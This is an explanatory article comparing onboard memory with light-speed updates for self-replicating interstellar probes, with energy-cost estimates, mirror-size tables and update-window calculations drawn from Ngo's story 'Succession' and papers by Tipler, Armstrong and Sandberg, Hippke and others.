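# Light-speed updates or onboard memory for coordinating interstellar machine colonies

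## What is the choice between sending updates and storing everything on board?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and other machinery, from material it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one yet, but they interest people who think about the far future because a handful of launches could, in principle, settle a whole galaxy. Whoever launches such a probe has to decide what information to store in its onboard memory and what to send later by light or radio, as a light-speed update. Updates travel from home, the star system or galaxy that launched the probe, to a colony, the machines and industry that the probe has built where it landed.

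Richard Ngo's short story "Succession" describes a mission that relies heavily on updates. Its narrator is a probe that spends tens of millions of years travelling to another galaxy and lands on a rocky planet with no fuel left and a mass of a few hundred kilograms. It had no mass to spare for good tools, so it takes several years to make the first copy of itself and half a century to make enough copies to start on anything else. The copies then build power stations, mines and factories. Their biggest project is a space telescope that can receive a stream of data from home, millions of light-years away. The stream contains software that was too large to carry and a more intelligent version of the probe's mind, designed for settling a galaxy rather than travelling to one. With the new mind installed, industry covers the planet within a few years, and after almost a century of further growth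 the colony starts launching probes at other galaxies. Home has also sent two upgrades in case the colony meets aliens. When an alien probe arrives, it also borrows a telescope to download a new mind from its own home.

Readers quickly noticed a problem with the plot, since storage can be so compact that the software would probably have fitted on board. Ngo agreed that this was probably a mistake and adopted a reader's suggestion that the telescope is there to receive whatever has been worked out at home since the launch.

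Ngo's probe lies between two extreme designs. At one extreme, the probe carries every blueprint, program and mind that will ever be used at the destination, so it needs no receiver and home need not send it anything. At the other, nearly everything arrives by light. *For interstellar travel transmission is much cheaper* (2014), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, describes a hypothetical machine, perhaps microscopic, that carries just enough information to start a factory. It first builds a receiving antenna, then receives all further instructions by light, including copies of people's minds. A builder could also load everything available at launch and still include an antenna for corrections, which is roughly the design Ngo's readers ended up with for his story.

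### How a self-replicating probe works

The theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine could in principle build any device, itself included, given materials and a construction program. In the notation of Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, lightly adapted, the process is

I₂ + M₁ → M₂

Machine M₁ follows instructions I₂ to build machine M₂. If the instructions describe M₁ itself, M₂ is a copy of M₁, and M₁ then only has to duplicate the instructions and give them to M₂. A machine has to travel to another star as matter, but its instructions can either travel in its memory or be sent later as radiation.

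Most later writers start from Frank Tipler's mission plan. *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), the Catalan version of a paper published in English in 1980, describes a payload with three parts: a self-replicating machine of human-level intelligence, a device to slow it down on arrival, and an engine or solar sail for moving around the target system. After arriving, the machine looks for raw material in asteroids, comets and other debris, which Tipler expects around practically every star. It copies itself, rebuilds the rocket that brought it, and launches the copies at the nearest stars to repeat the process. Once it has made enough copies, it can explore the system, report back, or build a habitat and populate it.

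The word "machine" may suggest something too simple. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticizes the way people picture a sort of metal bacterium, and suggests instead several types of robots that can replicate only as a group.

Tipler assumes that stars are 5 light-years apart, that probes travel at 5% of the speed of light, and that each new generation takes a century to build. Each 5-light-year step therefore takes 200 years, half in flight and half in construction, and the frontier crosses a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in 4 million years. With 1970s rockets, the crossing would take 300 million years, still a small fraction of the galaxy's age. The expansion uses few of home's resources because, as Wiley (2011) points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, home supplies only the first generation.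 All later generations are built with energy and material from the destinations.

It is disputed whether anyone could build self-replicating interstellar probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks self-replicating machinery may well arrive before interstellar engines, and expects the engines to become practical within about half a century. According to Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*, the space analyst Morris Jones said in a 2017 conference talk that these machines are probably impossible or impractical, and that ordinary robot probes need less technology. The choice between memory and updates arises only if Ellery is closer to being right.

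### Light lag

A probe can never outrun a message. Radio waves and laser light have no mass and travel at exactly the speed of light, *c*. Because a probe has mass, the energy needed to accelerate it grows without limit as it nears *c*. At 0.1*c*, its energy of motion is about 0.5% of the energy equivalent of its mass (the *mc*² of Einstein's formula). At 0.9999*c*, the cruising speed in Ngo's story, it is about 70 times *mc*². Relativity also rules out any signal faster than light, because some observers would see it arrive before it left.

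Light lag is the time a signal takes to travel from sender to receiver, so a distance in light-years gives the lag in years. A colony at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about four light-years away and would wait eight years for the answer to a question it sent home, which is awkward but fits within a career. At 1,000 light-years, still inside the Milky Way, a message that arrives today was sent in the eleventh century, and the reply will arrive in the thirty-first. One jump in "Succession" is fifty million light-years, roughly the distance to the Virgo Cluster of galaxies. At that distance, a question and its answer take 100 million years, longer than the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out.

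Even the shortest of these lags changes how a probe has to work. Present-day planetary probes can handle small surprises, but they wait for orders from Earth when they meet something new. Hein and Baxter note that a probe at Alpha Centauri could not rely on such orders, so it needs enough judgement on board to cope alone.

At the longest range, 50 million light-years, news of a landing reaches home about 100 million years after launch, even if the probe flew at almost the speed of light. For its software to be there when the colony's telescope opens, home has to start transmitting tens of millions of years before it can know whether any probe survived. In the story, collisions with dust destroy more than 99% of the probes.

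### Why some machine has to arrive first

An update also needs a receiver, so unless somebody at the destination already has an antenna, a probe has to make the trip, at less than the speed of light. A radio beam that falls on a lifeless planet only warms the ground very slightly. It supplies the *I* of von Neumann's scheme without the *M*. The senders can choose only how little to send with the probe. The seed is the smallest set of hardware and stored information with which a probe can start a colony and build a receiver.

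Nobody knows how large the seed has to be. The microscopic machine in the SelfAwarePatterns post and the few hundred kilograms in "Succession" are guesses with no design behind them. Robert Freitas, who published the first quantitative engineering study of a self-replicating starship in 1980, described a seed factory of about 443 tons that would spend 500 years growing before it built any new probes. Hein and Baxter, extrapolating from 2018 computing trends, estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. Storing a mind takes much less mass than running one, so a small probe could carry a large mind as inert data and start it up after building the hardware. A weak onboard computer is therefore not, by itself, a reason to send the better mind by radio.

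Some parts are hard to leave out of the seed because they are hard to make on site. In a near-term concept that Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published in 2021, the probe reproduces about 70% of its mass on site and carries the microchips, solar cells and circuitry from home. Radio can deliver plans for a chip factory but not the chips themselves, and the plans help only if the machines on the ground can already build the factory.

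*More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the recent history of self-replicating machines, reports that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested in 1967 keeping information and control outside the replicator. Its surroundings would supply both, as they might also supply energy, raw materials and prefabricated parts. Zuse admitted that one could then ask how far the machine was replicating *itself*, but he suspected that this approach was the most useful in practice. A cable can carry the instructions in a workshop on Earth, but a replicator at another star would need an antenna, which is one of the things the seed must be able to build unaided.

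### From messenger probes to travelling minds

Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, began with the difficulty of beaming radio signals at worlds where nobody may be listening. Suppose the nearest advanced society is 100 light-years away. About a thousand suitable stars lie within that distance of it, so to reach us it would have to run a thousand transmitters for years, each well above a megawatt, and for nearly all of Earth's history nobody here could have heard them. Bracewell thought it more likely that such a society would send each star a modest probe, which would orbit there on stellar power and wait. Because matter travels so slowly between stars, he wanted even the first probe to hold a "quite elaborate store of information" and a computer able to hold a conversation. A probe might report home by relay from star to star, but he describes no messages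 going the other way. The probe does not copy itself, and it carries everything it will ever say from launch.

Self-replicating spacecraft have a separate and older history. *More Recent Developments* traces them to J. D. Bernal in the 1920s and credits Michael Arbib with proposing their use for communication in 1974. Arbib's machines would reproduce after every fixed distance travelled, so their density would remain constant as the sphere of machines grew, whereas a radio signal weakens as it spreads.

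Tipler argued that we are alone, since probes from any other civilisation would already be here. He also considered whether a probe should carry all its data or receive some later. One of the probe's possible jobs is to synthesise a fertilised egg and raise the child with robots. If the genetic data put too much strain on the probe's memory, Tipler says, the data could be sent from home by microwave when the synthesis was due to begin, or once the probe had built enough storage at its destination. He also answers the worry that a slow probe will be out of date on arrival. In the Catalan text, the machine is merely programmed to build the latest devices when it gets there. In the English original, which *More Recent Developments* quotes, the machine "can be instructed by radio" and so, in a fundamental sense, cannot become obsolete.

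Shortage of memory and the need to keep a machine current are separate reasons for sending updates. The first looks weak now that storage is so dense, but no amount of storage could hold discoveries made after launch. Ngo's readers moved from the first reason to the second within a few comments. Tipler's own plan for getting started relies on memory. A cheap chemical rocket takes thousands of years to carry a machine to the nearest star, with the plans for a much faster probe stored on board. The machine then builds the fast probes there. He adds that the machine might develop the technology itself, in which case the information would come from neither updates nor memory.

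Freitas (1983), in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, argued that spacecraft are superior to electromagnetic waves for both exploration and communication. Scheffer (1994), in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox*, argued that if minds can run on computers that resemble ours in some basic respects, they can travel as data by radio, which is many orders of magnitude cheaper than moving matter. A young society would then do better to join an existing galactic civilisation than to colonise the galaxy itself. This saving requires a receiver at the destination, so the first settlers of an empty galaxy would still have to ship hardware.

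In *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* (2005), Vahe Gurzadyan proposed using hardware and signals in sequence, so that life could spread as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Gurzadyan puts this below 10¹¹ bits for the human genome, which is a generous bound because encoding its 2.9 billion base pairs at two bits each takes only about 6 billion bits. About 99% of mouse genes resemble human ones, so once the package includes the human genome, each further species adds few bits, and a compressed record of all terrestrial life becomes short enough to transmit.

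Self-replicating automata must build the network before anyone can travel this way. Each one copies itself on arrival and sends the copies on in several directions. At 0.001*c*, a hop of one parsec (3.26 light-years) takes about 3,000 years. Gurzadyan allows ten thousand hops for the Galaxy, for a total of 30 million years. He leaves out construction time, but Tipler's century at each stop would add only a million years. After that, he writes, sending "packed travellers" could be as ordinary as air travel.

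Gurzadyan's measure, the length of the shortest program, depends on the computer that will run it. The difference between computers is at most a constant, in effect the length of a translator from one to another, and theorists can usually ignore it. But at a star with no computer, nothing can run the program, and a genome also needs a cell to read it and a substitute for a womb. The automata have to provide all of these, so his scheme transmits the genomes and uses onboard memory for the automata, which arrive first.

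Wiley argues that in a civilisation of computerised minds, exploration and colonisation become the same mission and "even ride the same starships". *Dreaming of von Neumann* (Centauri Dreams, 2008) describes the opposite arrangement, in which probes build receivers and uploaded people follow as data streams. Max Tegmark's 2017 version is the closest to Ngo's. Its probes prepare a planet and then set up a superintelligent AI, perhaps using information sent from home.

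How a civilisation divides information between updates and onboard memory affects cost, capability, drift and control. Home must accelerate and brake every gram of memory, while updates need a transmitter at one end and an antenna at the other. The division also determines what a colony can do on arrival and how much of home's later work ever reaches it. A colony that receives no updates can check itself only against its own copies, so copying errors and changes in its goals can build up over the generations. One reader of "Succession" liked the receiving telescope because it might keep probes in step with their makers over aeons. If a colony never builds one, home cannot influence it after it lands.

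## Is it cheaper to carry information or to beam it?

Whether carrying memory or beaming updates takes fewer resources depends mostly on the probe's speed, the engine that slows it down, and the size of the telescopes at home and at the colony. Estimates of the resources needed to land one gram of memory in another galaxy differ by a factor of more than twenty million.

### What a gram holds and what it costs to deliver

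Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, and concluded that data storage would barely constrain the probes' design. DNA holds about 10²¹ bits per gram, and experimenters have stored several megabits at close to that density. The densest medium Armstrong and Sandberg could reasonably imagine is a diamond in which carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms stand for 0 and 1, which would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. One gram could store all the world's data, on the estimate they cite, along with the brain connections of everyone in Britain, if each person's take up 100 terabytes.

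*Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) assumes that inscribed matter, meaning information written into a physical object and transported, can hold 10²³ bits per gram. The medium is a molecular tape, a long chain of carbon atoms in which the atoms attached to each carbon encode a digit. The assumed density looks about ten times too high, because the stable, fluorine-based tape the paper prefers weighs around 100 atomic mass units per three-valued digit. That works out at 10²² bits per gram before any casing or error correction.

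At densities like these, Armstrong and Sandberg expect the probe's AI and all its blueprints to weigh no more than a few grams. They put the whole replicator, the part that lands and copies itself, at 30 grams including its manipulator arms. They base that figure on an analogy with living things such as a one-gram acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making acorns. Nobody knows how to engineer anything similar, so they also keep an upper limit of 500 tons, from Freitas's 1980 design. A few grams of memory would be perhaps a tenth of the mass of the 30-gram replicator and a negligible part of the 500-ton one.

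The probe carries no fuel for speeding up. A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, does that work, and its power comes from a swarm of solar collectors that machines have built out of the planet Mercury in about 31 years. But nothing waits at the other end to catch the probe, so it has to bring a rocket and the fuel to stop itself. If it cruises at a fraction β of the speed of light and its engine's exhaust leaves at speed *u*, the relativistic rocket equation gives

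launch mass ÷ delivered mass = [(1 + β) / (1 − β)]^(*c*/2*u*)

Exhaust speed is in the exponent of the rocket equation, so a slower exhaust greatly increases the mass needed at launch. Armstrong and Sandberg give antimatter fuel an exhaust speed of 0.567*c*, at which a probe travelling at 99% of light speed needs about 107 grams at launch for each gram delivered. Fusion's exhaust speed is only 0.084*c*, so even a probe travelling at 0.8*c* needs about 450,000 grams at launch for each gram delivered.

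These ratios sound worse than they are. Launching a gram's worth of antimatter-braked probe takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, and making the antimatter adds another 10¹⁶ if the process wastes nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one survives the dust, which brings the total to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. The Sun gives off that much in seven billionths of a second. With the swarm's full output, they could launch at some four billion galaxies in under two and a half hours, and an extra gram in every replicator would add less than five minutes. (The six hours in their title belong to the fusion version.)

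In the discussion of "Succession", Ngo estimated that sending a single gram would take 100 million kilograms of antimatter. He multiplied a fuel factor of one billion by the 100 probes he assumed would be launched for each one that arrives. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the same gram needs a little over four kilograms at launch, including spare probes.

Some of the gap comes from speed. Ngo's probes fly at 0.9999*c*, and at that speed Armstrong and Sandberg's engine would need about 6,200 grams of fuel per gram delivered instead of 107. Ngo's heavier losses add a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of about 160,000 comes from the engine. A fuel factor of one billion corresponds to an exhaust speed of roughly 0.24*c*, less than half of the antimatter figure above. Ngo gives no engine design that would settle which exhaust speed is more realistic. Even with his fuel factor, he called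 the gram a small proportion of the total, because his probe weighs a few hundred kilograms, though he thought the extra fuel made beaming more likely to be the better choice.

Memory adds serious mass only when it has to store a population. Ngo pointed out that a civilisation in the new galaxy might contain trillions of complex minds. Storing one trillion of them at 100 terabytes each would take 8 × 10²⁶ bits, which is roughly a tonne of DNA or 16 kilograms of isotopic diamond. A tonne is about 30,000 times the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator. If each of their probes carried a tonne of DNA, the launches would take about eight years of the swarm's output instead of two and a half hours, a large increase but hardly prohibitive for the swarm's owner. Delivering the DNA to one galaxy would use 17 days of the Sun's entire output, by Ngo's estimate of the energy required.

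### Why beams get dearer with distance

A beam of light of wavelength λ leaving a mirror of width *D* spreads by an angle of about 1.22 λ/*D*, so at twice the distance the same energy covers four times the area and a telescope of fixed size catches a quarter as much. A probe, by contrast, needs no more energy to keep moving once it is up to speed, so its energy per bit depends on its speed and hardly at all on how far it goes.

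To show how large the losses are, Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, imagine a 100-metre X-ray transmitter pointed at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The beam arrives roughly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a 100-metre telescope catches less than one photon in a billion billion.

X-rays are the best choice for the beam. Halving the wavelength halves the beam's width, so four times as many of the photons land on the receiver. Each photon takes twice as much energy to send, so the receiver collects twice as many photons for the same energy. This gain stops at a wavelength of about one nanometre, because a mirror cannot be smoother than the atoms it is made of.

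Hippke and colleagues put the two channels into the same unit, bits delivered per joule. For a beam they use

bits per joule = *D*⁴ / (λ *d*²)

where *D* is the width in metres of both the transmitter and the receiver, λ is in nanometres and the distance *d* is in parsecs. It assumes one bit per photon. The width enters to the fourth power because a wider transmitter narrows the beam and a wider receiver catches more of it, and each effect goes as the square. For a probe they use

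bits per joule = *S* / (γ *v*²)

where *S* is the storage density in bits per kilogram, *v* is the speed in metres per second, and γ is the Lorentz factor, which is close to 1 for slow probes and grows without limit near the speed of light. Their formula charges for the energy of motion twice, once to launch the probe and once to stop it.

At 0.1*c* and 10²³ bits per gram, a probe delivers about 10¹¹ bits per joule. For a beam to match that over the 1.3 parsecs to Alpha Centauri, they say both mirrors would have to be 1 km wide. Their own formula gives about 640 metres, so they rounded up generously. The required width grows with the square root of the distance, reaching 27 km at 1,000 parsecs by their figures. Beams cannot match the bits per joule of slow probes. *Benchmarking information carriers* (Hippke, 2017), a survey of every carrier that physicists have suggested, gives 1,000 km for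 the Alpha Centauri link at a wavelength of one micrometre. The formula yields less than 4 km, so that number is probably a mistake.

A receiver can be much smaller if it uses a star's gravity as a lens. The gravity bends passing light towards a line on the star's far side. A telescope on that line, at least 546 times as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun, receives a much brighter signal from the distant transmitter. According to *Interstellar communication. II. Application to the solar gravitational lens* (2017), a telescope one metre wide can receive as much data there as an ordinary one 13 to 75 km wide. One design adds a second spacecraft, about 10 metres across and flying 78 km from the telescope, to block the star's glare. Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, finds that the best devices are only metres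 in size, because larger ones smear the signal in time.

Hippke and colleagues conclude that a metre-wide transmitter aimed at such a receiver outperforms a probe at 0.1*c* over 1.3 parsecs, and matches it out to about a thousand parsecs. By their formula, though, the link falls about 30 times short of the probe even at 1.3 parsecs. To match the probe, the transmitter would have to be 5 or 6 metres wide at that distance and about 4 km wide at a thousand parsecs. Lenses therefore help a great deal, but less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

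### Messages in bottles

The idea that matter might be a better carrier than radio comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization* (Rose and Wright, 2004) showed that an inscribed object can take far less energy to send than a radio message if the sender is in no hurry. The standard example compares radio between two dishes the size of the 305-metre Arecibo telescope, 10,000 light-years apart, with a package that travels at a thousandth of the speed of light and takes ten million years to arrive. In *ET Might Write, Not Radiate* (Rose and Wright, 2006), radio takes at least 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much energy as the package. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (Rose and Mian, 2016) repeats the result but adds that it indicates how aliens would communicate only if energy is a fair proxy for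 engineering difficulty.

That factor covers only the energy of launching the message. With a good engine, braking multiplies the mass by 4.6, or by 4.4 million if the package flies ten times faster. A rock shield three metres in radius, enough to keep a tenth of a bacterial population alive for ten million years, adds a factor of 3.4 million. With these additions, Rose's *Cosmic Communications* puts the advantage of carrying information at 10⁸, and only for messages longer than about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly the text in the Library of Congress. In *Message in a bottle*, a commentary in *Nature*, the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan (2004) writes that all the information on Earth might fit into one gram, but that gram would need a 10,000-kilogram cocoon to launch, protect and stop it.

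A colonising mission changes this comparison in two ways. First, the cocoon no longer adds to the energy needed, because the probe is going anyway and already has an engine and a shield. An additional gram of memory requires only the energy to move its own mass, so even a short message takes little energy to carry if the sender knows it before launch. Second, colonising probes need to travel fast. At 0.99*c*, a gram has about 12 million times the kinetic energy that it has at a thousandth of *c*. Extending Rose and Wright's radio link from 10,000 to 50 million light-years increases the energy needed for radio by a similar factor, 25 million. Two Arecibo dishes would therefore still need about 10¹⁶ times as much energy as a fast probe to send the same message, not counting the probe's braking fuel. To compete, beams would need far larger apertures or far shorter wavelengths.

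In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) use data rates to argue for sending matter rather than a beam when distances are long and messages are large. A package that holds *B* bits and covers a distance *r* at speed *v* has an average rate of *Bv*/*r*, so its rate falls in proportion to distance, while a beam's rate falls with the square of the distance. This is true only of a single package. If the home system sends one every day, one arrives every day after the first, so distance affects the delay but not the rate. Vidal, Fields and colleagues also propose a hybrid probe with a large onboard library and antennas for conversation, which is close to a colonising probe with a receiver.

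### A calculation for 50 million light-years

Ngo said he had no idea how much it would cost to send signals 50 million light-years. Nobody seems to have published an answer, so the table gives a rough one calculated from the formulas above. The calculation starts with the energy needed to deliver one gram of memory holding 10²³ bits, then finds how wide two equal X-ray mirrors would have to be to send the same bits with the same energy. It uses the exact relativistic kinetic energy, (γ − 1)*mc*², because the simple formula for probes fails near the speed of light. The rows with fuel also include the energy needed to make any antimatter.

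| How the gram travels | Energy per gram delivered | Width of both mirrors for equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99*c*, launch energy alone | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 450 km |
| 0.99*c*, with antimatter for braking | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ J | 140 km |
| 0.99*c*, antimatter, 40 probes per arrival | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 55 km |
| 0.8*c*, fusion braking, 2 probes per arrival | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ J | 26 km |
| 0.9999*c*, same antimatter engine, 100 probes per arrival | 3.9 × 10²¹ J | 9 km |
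| 0.9999*c*, Ngo's fuel factor, 100 probes per arrival | 6.4 × 10²⁶ J | 0.44 km |

Beaming is cheaper than carrying if the mirrors are wider than the figure in the last column. Ngo's hunch is right on his own numbers, since two X-ray telescopes less than half a kilometre wide would make the beam cheaper than his antimatter. On Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, home and the colony would each need a mirror the size of a large city for beaming to be cheaper.

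The 40 spare probes may be too many here. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that number for the most distant reachable galaxies, billions of light-years away. At 50 million light-years, their dust formula gives a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre about a 99% chance of getting through, so 140 km would be the fairer figure. Dust inside galaxies is much thicker, though, and they warn that a direct launch from the Sun may not be feasible.

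The result depends only weakly on the storage medium because the mirror width enters the calculation to the fourth power. Replacing the 10²³ bits per gram with DNA's storage density, which is about a hundred times lower, shrinks the mirrors only from 55 km to 17 km.

Sending this much data also takes a long time. A 55 km pair running on a gigawatt would need about 86 years to transmit one gram's worth of data, and nearly 700,000 years to transmit a trillion minds. Smaller equipment is far too slow for bulk data. Hippke and Forgan's "advanced, but still plausible" link, with 100-metre mirrors and a gigawatt, would deliver around 400 bits per second at this distance. It could send several books a day, but would need seven trillion years to send a gram's worth of data.

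This comparison makes beaming look better than it is. The mirrors have to be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. The makers of the Chandra space telescope achieved this on mirrors of ordinary size, but Hippke and Forgan do not know whether an array of many small X-ray mirrors could act as one large one, as radio dishes do. They also estimate that X-ray lasers in 2017 were about a factor of 100 short of being cost-efficient. Noise is a smaller problem because the X-ray sky is dark, and background light should reduce performance by no more than a factor of a few.

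Pointing the beam is the hardest part. A beam from a 55 km transmitter would be about 20 million km wide on arrival, narrower than Mercury's orbit. Stars in a galaxy like ours move at around 200 km per second, so one could cross from the middle of the beam to its edge in 15 hours. Because the light lag is 50 million years each way, the sender would have to predict 100 million years of the star's motion to within about 10 million km, while the gravity of other stars keeps altering its path. The sender would also have to know which star the probe chose, and in "Succession" the probe picks a system for its mix of planets.

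Home could avoid aiming by broadcasting radio waves to the entire galaxy. Rose and Wright's formula gives the least energy a radio message needs. If the colony has a 55 km dish and the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, broadcasting one gram's worth of data would take at least 9 × 10³² joules, or nearly four weeks of the Sun's total output. Carrying the gram would take about 300 trillion times less energy. Broadcasting only one gigabyte, however, would take about as much energy as delivering 26 grams of memory, and every colony in the galaxy with a large enough dish could receive it.

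The table's figures for carrying memory are idealised too. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe has no shield, while Hippke and colleagues cite a need for 10 metres of titanium at 0.995*c*. A shield that thick would weigh about 4.5 kg for each square centimetre it covered, nearly as much as the 5 kg that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the entire antimatter-braked probe at launch. But the probe could drop its shield before braking, and extra memory would need no extra shielding if the builders made the probe longer rather than wider. Hippke and colleagues also doubt that stored data would survive radiation damage over the millions of years between galaxies, a concern separate from cost.

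### Costs outside the formulas

Ngo suspected that the time a colony spends building its telescope might matter more than the energy. A mirror 55 km wide would weigh about nine million tonnes if it were as heavy per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors. A probe that has just landed, with a few copies of itself and no factories, could not build one. A colony that is already taking a planet apart would need only a tiny fraction of the material it handles, though it would have to build the mirror very precisely. Building the telescope would therefore take a lot of the colony's time only if it needed the update early, so whatever it needs early is best carried on board.

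The formula depends on the product of the two widths, so a transmitter 1,000 km wide at home would let the colony use a 3 km telescope, though the narrower beam would be even harder to aim. A gravitational lens would help more. With its star as the lens and a one-metre telescope, the colony could match the 55 km pair if home's transmitter were about 40 km wide. It would still have to send the telescope out more than 500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun and keep it aligned. *Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI* (2021) treats keeping such a station working for a long time as an unsolved engineering problem.

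Home must also keep transmitting if it uses a beam. Hippke's survey lists the operating cost of inscribed matter as zero, because the sender can switch everything off once the object has left. A beam that arrives before the telescope is ready is lost. Hippke and colleagues compare it to a live television broadcast, and a probe to a letter waiting in the mailbox. Rose and Wright estimate how often aliens would have to repeat a message if they did not know when anyone would be listening. If civilisations arise at a given star once in a billion years and last a million, the aliens would have to repeat it about 200,000 times for a 99% chance that somebody hears it.

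The senders at home are better placed than that, since they know roughly when their probes are due, but they don't know how long the probes will take to build a telescope or whether they survived. Suppose they repeat the 86-year transmission for 100,000 years to be safe. The repeats multiply the beam's energy use by about 1,200, so the mirrors have to be about 320 km wide instead of 55 km for beaming to use as little energy as carrying.

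Vidal and colleagues mention relays as a way to reduce inverse-square losses. If ten equal hops replace one long one, each hop needs a hundredth of the energy, so the total falls to a tenth. But this requires nine more stations with full-sized mirrors and power, either between the galaxies or in galaxies along the way.

The one detailed cost comparison covers a much smaller system. *Relaying Swarms of Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison, 2020) considers very light probes that fly past a nearby star and send their data back to Earth. Each probe either transmits directly to a large collector on Earth or relays its data through the probes behind it. The relay chain needs a much smaller collector, but the probes' mirrors are also small, so the chain carries little data unless launches are very frequent. One missing probe can also cut off all those beyond it. Direct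 transmission was much cheaper. Unlike these small, moving relays, a chain of settled colonies with large telescopes would avoid the data limit, but losing one colony could still cut off those beyond it.

### Sending the update as cargo

Home can also send new information to the colony on a later probe. Ngo suggested this for the trillions of minds, since home could wait until the first wave of colonising probes had left and launch capacity was less scarce. Hippke and colleagues describe a similar approach in which two civilisations make contact through a slow stream of photons, agree on the details, and then exchange bulk data by probe.

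Over 50 million light-years, cargo at 0.99*c* arrives about 500,000 years after a light signal sent on the same day. At 0.9999*c* the gap is 5,000 years. But the cargo probe can correct its own course as it approaches, so the senders do not have to predict where a star will be in 50 million years. The colony needs no giant telescope to receive the information, and the cargo can wait if the colony is not ready. The probe could also bring microchips and other parts that are hard to make on site.

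Cargo may even take less energy per gram than the memory on the first probe, because by then a colony is there to catch it. At 0.99*c*, most of the launch energy goes into accelerating the fuel needed for braking. Hippke and colleagues note that a receiver could in theory stop an incoming object and recover nearly all its energy, but they leave this out of their comparison because it would require megastructures. A mature colony is one of the few places where these might be built. If the colony did the braking, the energy needed at home for each gram would fall by a factor of more than 100.

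Sending a gram of cargo at half the speed of light, with antimatter brakes and two probes per delivery, takes about 7,000 times less energy than sending it at 0.99*c* with forty probes. The cargo arrives 50 million years after the light signal. That would be too late to correct the colony's software, but it might be acceptable for an archive or for a population of stored minds that don't need to arrive sooner.

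## What can updates add that a probe could not carry?

A few grams of memory can hold almost everything the home civilization knows at launch, so the best reason to send updates is to deliver what it learns afterwards. How much of that can arrive by the time the probe lands depends on the probe's speed and the distance it travels.

### The update window

Suppose a probe flies a distance *D* at a steady speed *v*. It arrives after a time *D*/*v*, while a signal covers the same distance in *D*/*c*. Home can therefore go on working after the launch and still get its results there first, as long as it sends them within a time

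*W* = *D*/*v* − *D*/*c* = *D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

*W*, the update window, is the period after launch during which work done at home can produce results that reach the colony by the time its probe arrives. It equals how much earlier a flash of light would arrive if it left with the probe. The formula leaves out the time spent speeding up and braking. It also leaves out the expansion of the universe, which makes little difference at the distances below. The four cases in the table are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published source.

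| Mission | Flight time | Update window | Window plus 50 years to build a receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years at 0.1*c* | 100 years | 90 years | 140 years |
| 10 light-years at 0.99*c* | 10.1 years | about 5 weeks | about 50 years |
| 50 million light-years at 0.99*c* | 50.5 million years | 505,000 years | 505,000 years |
| 50 million light-years at 0.9999*c* | 50 million years | 5,000 years | 5,050 years |

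The window for sending updates that arrive no later than the probe takes up 90% of the flight at 0.1*c*, 1% at 0.99*c* and 0.01% at 0.9999*c*. Updates therefore add most on slow or distant missions. A probe to a nearby star misses almost a century of progress at home if it travels at 0.1*c*, but only about a month at 0.99*c*. Over 50 million light-years, even a probe at 0.9999*c* misses about 5,000 years of progress, roughly the length of written history.

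The last column adds fifty years for building a receiver, which is roughly how long Ngo's probe takes to make enough copies of itself to start on other projects. On the fast trip to a nearby star, nearly all of the colony's backlog builds up after landing, while it has no receiver. Once the receiver works, the colony stops falling further behind, because each year it receives another year of home's work, delayed only by the light lag. But it will have missed any updates that arrived earlier, unless home sends them again.

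A probe with a good enough antenna could also receive updates during the flight. At 0.1*c*, a message sent from home one year after launch takes about six weeks to reach the probe. At 0.99*c*, it takes 99 years. Over the whole flight, the probe receives exactly one update window's worth of news, so at high speed the news arrives very slowly.

### What an update can change

The most valuable update may be a better AI. Hein and Baxter's mission designs include a "traveling AI". If AI is advancing quickly at home, engineers there could transmit a newer version to replace the one on board. Hein and Baxter point out that engineers already update spacecraft software in flight. A copy of the AI could also explore one system and then be sent by radio to a probe in another, keeping what it had learned.

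Updates can also improve hardware that a colony builds after the plans arrive, which could speed up the settlement of a whole galaxy. Tipler's frontier moves at an average of only 0.025*c*, including a century of construction at each stop, so radio easily catches up with it. If engineers at home invented a probe ten times faster 1,000 years after the first launch, the plans would reach the outermost colonies about 26 years later, based on Tipler's figures (the calculation is not his). Each 5-light-year step would then take 110 years instead of 200, and crossing the galaxy would take about 2.2 million years instead of 4 million.

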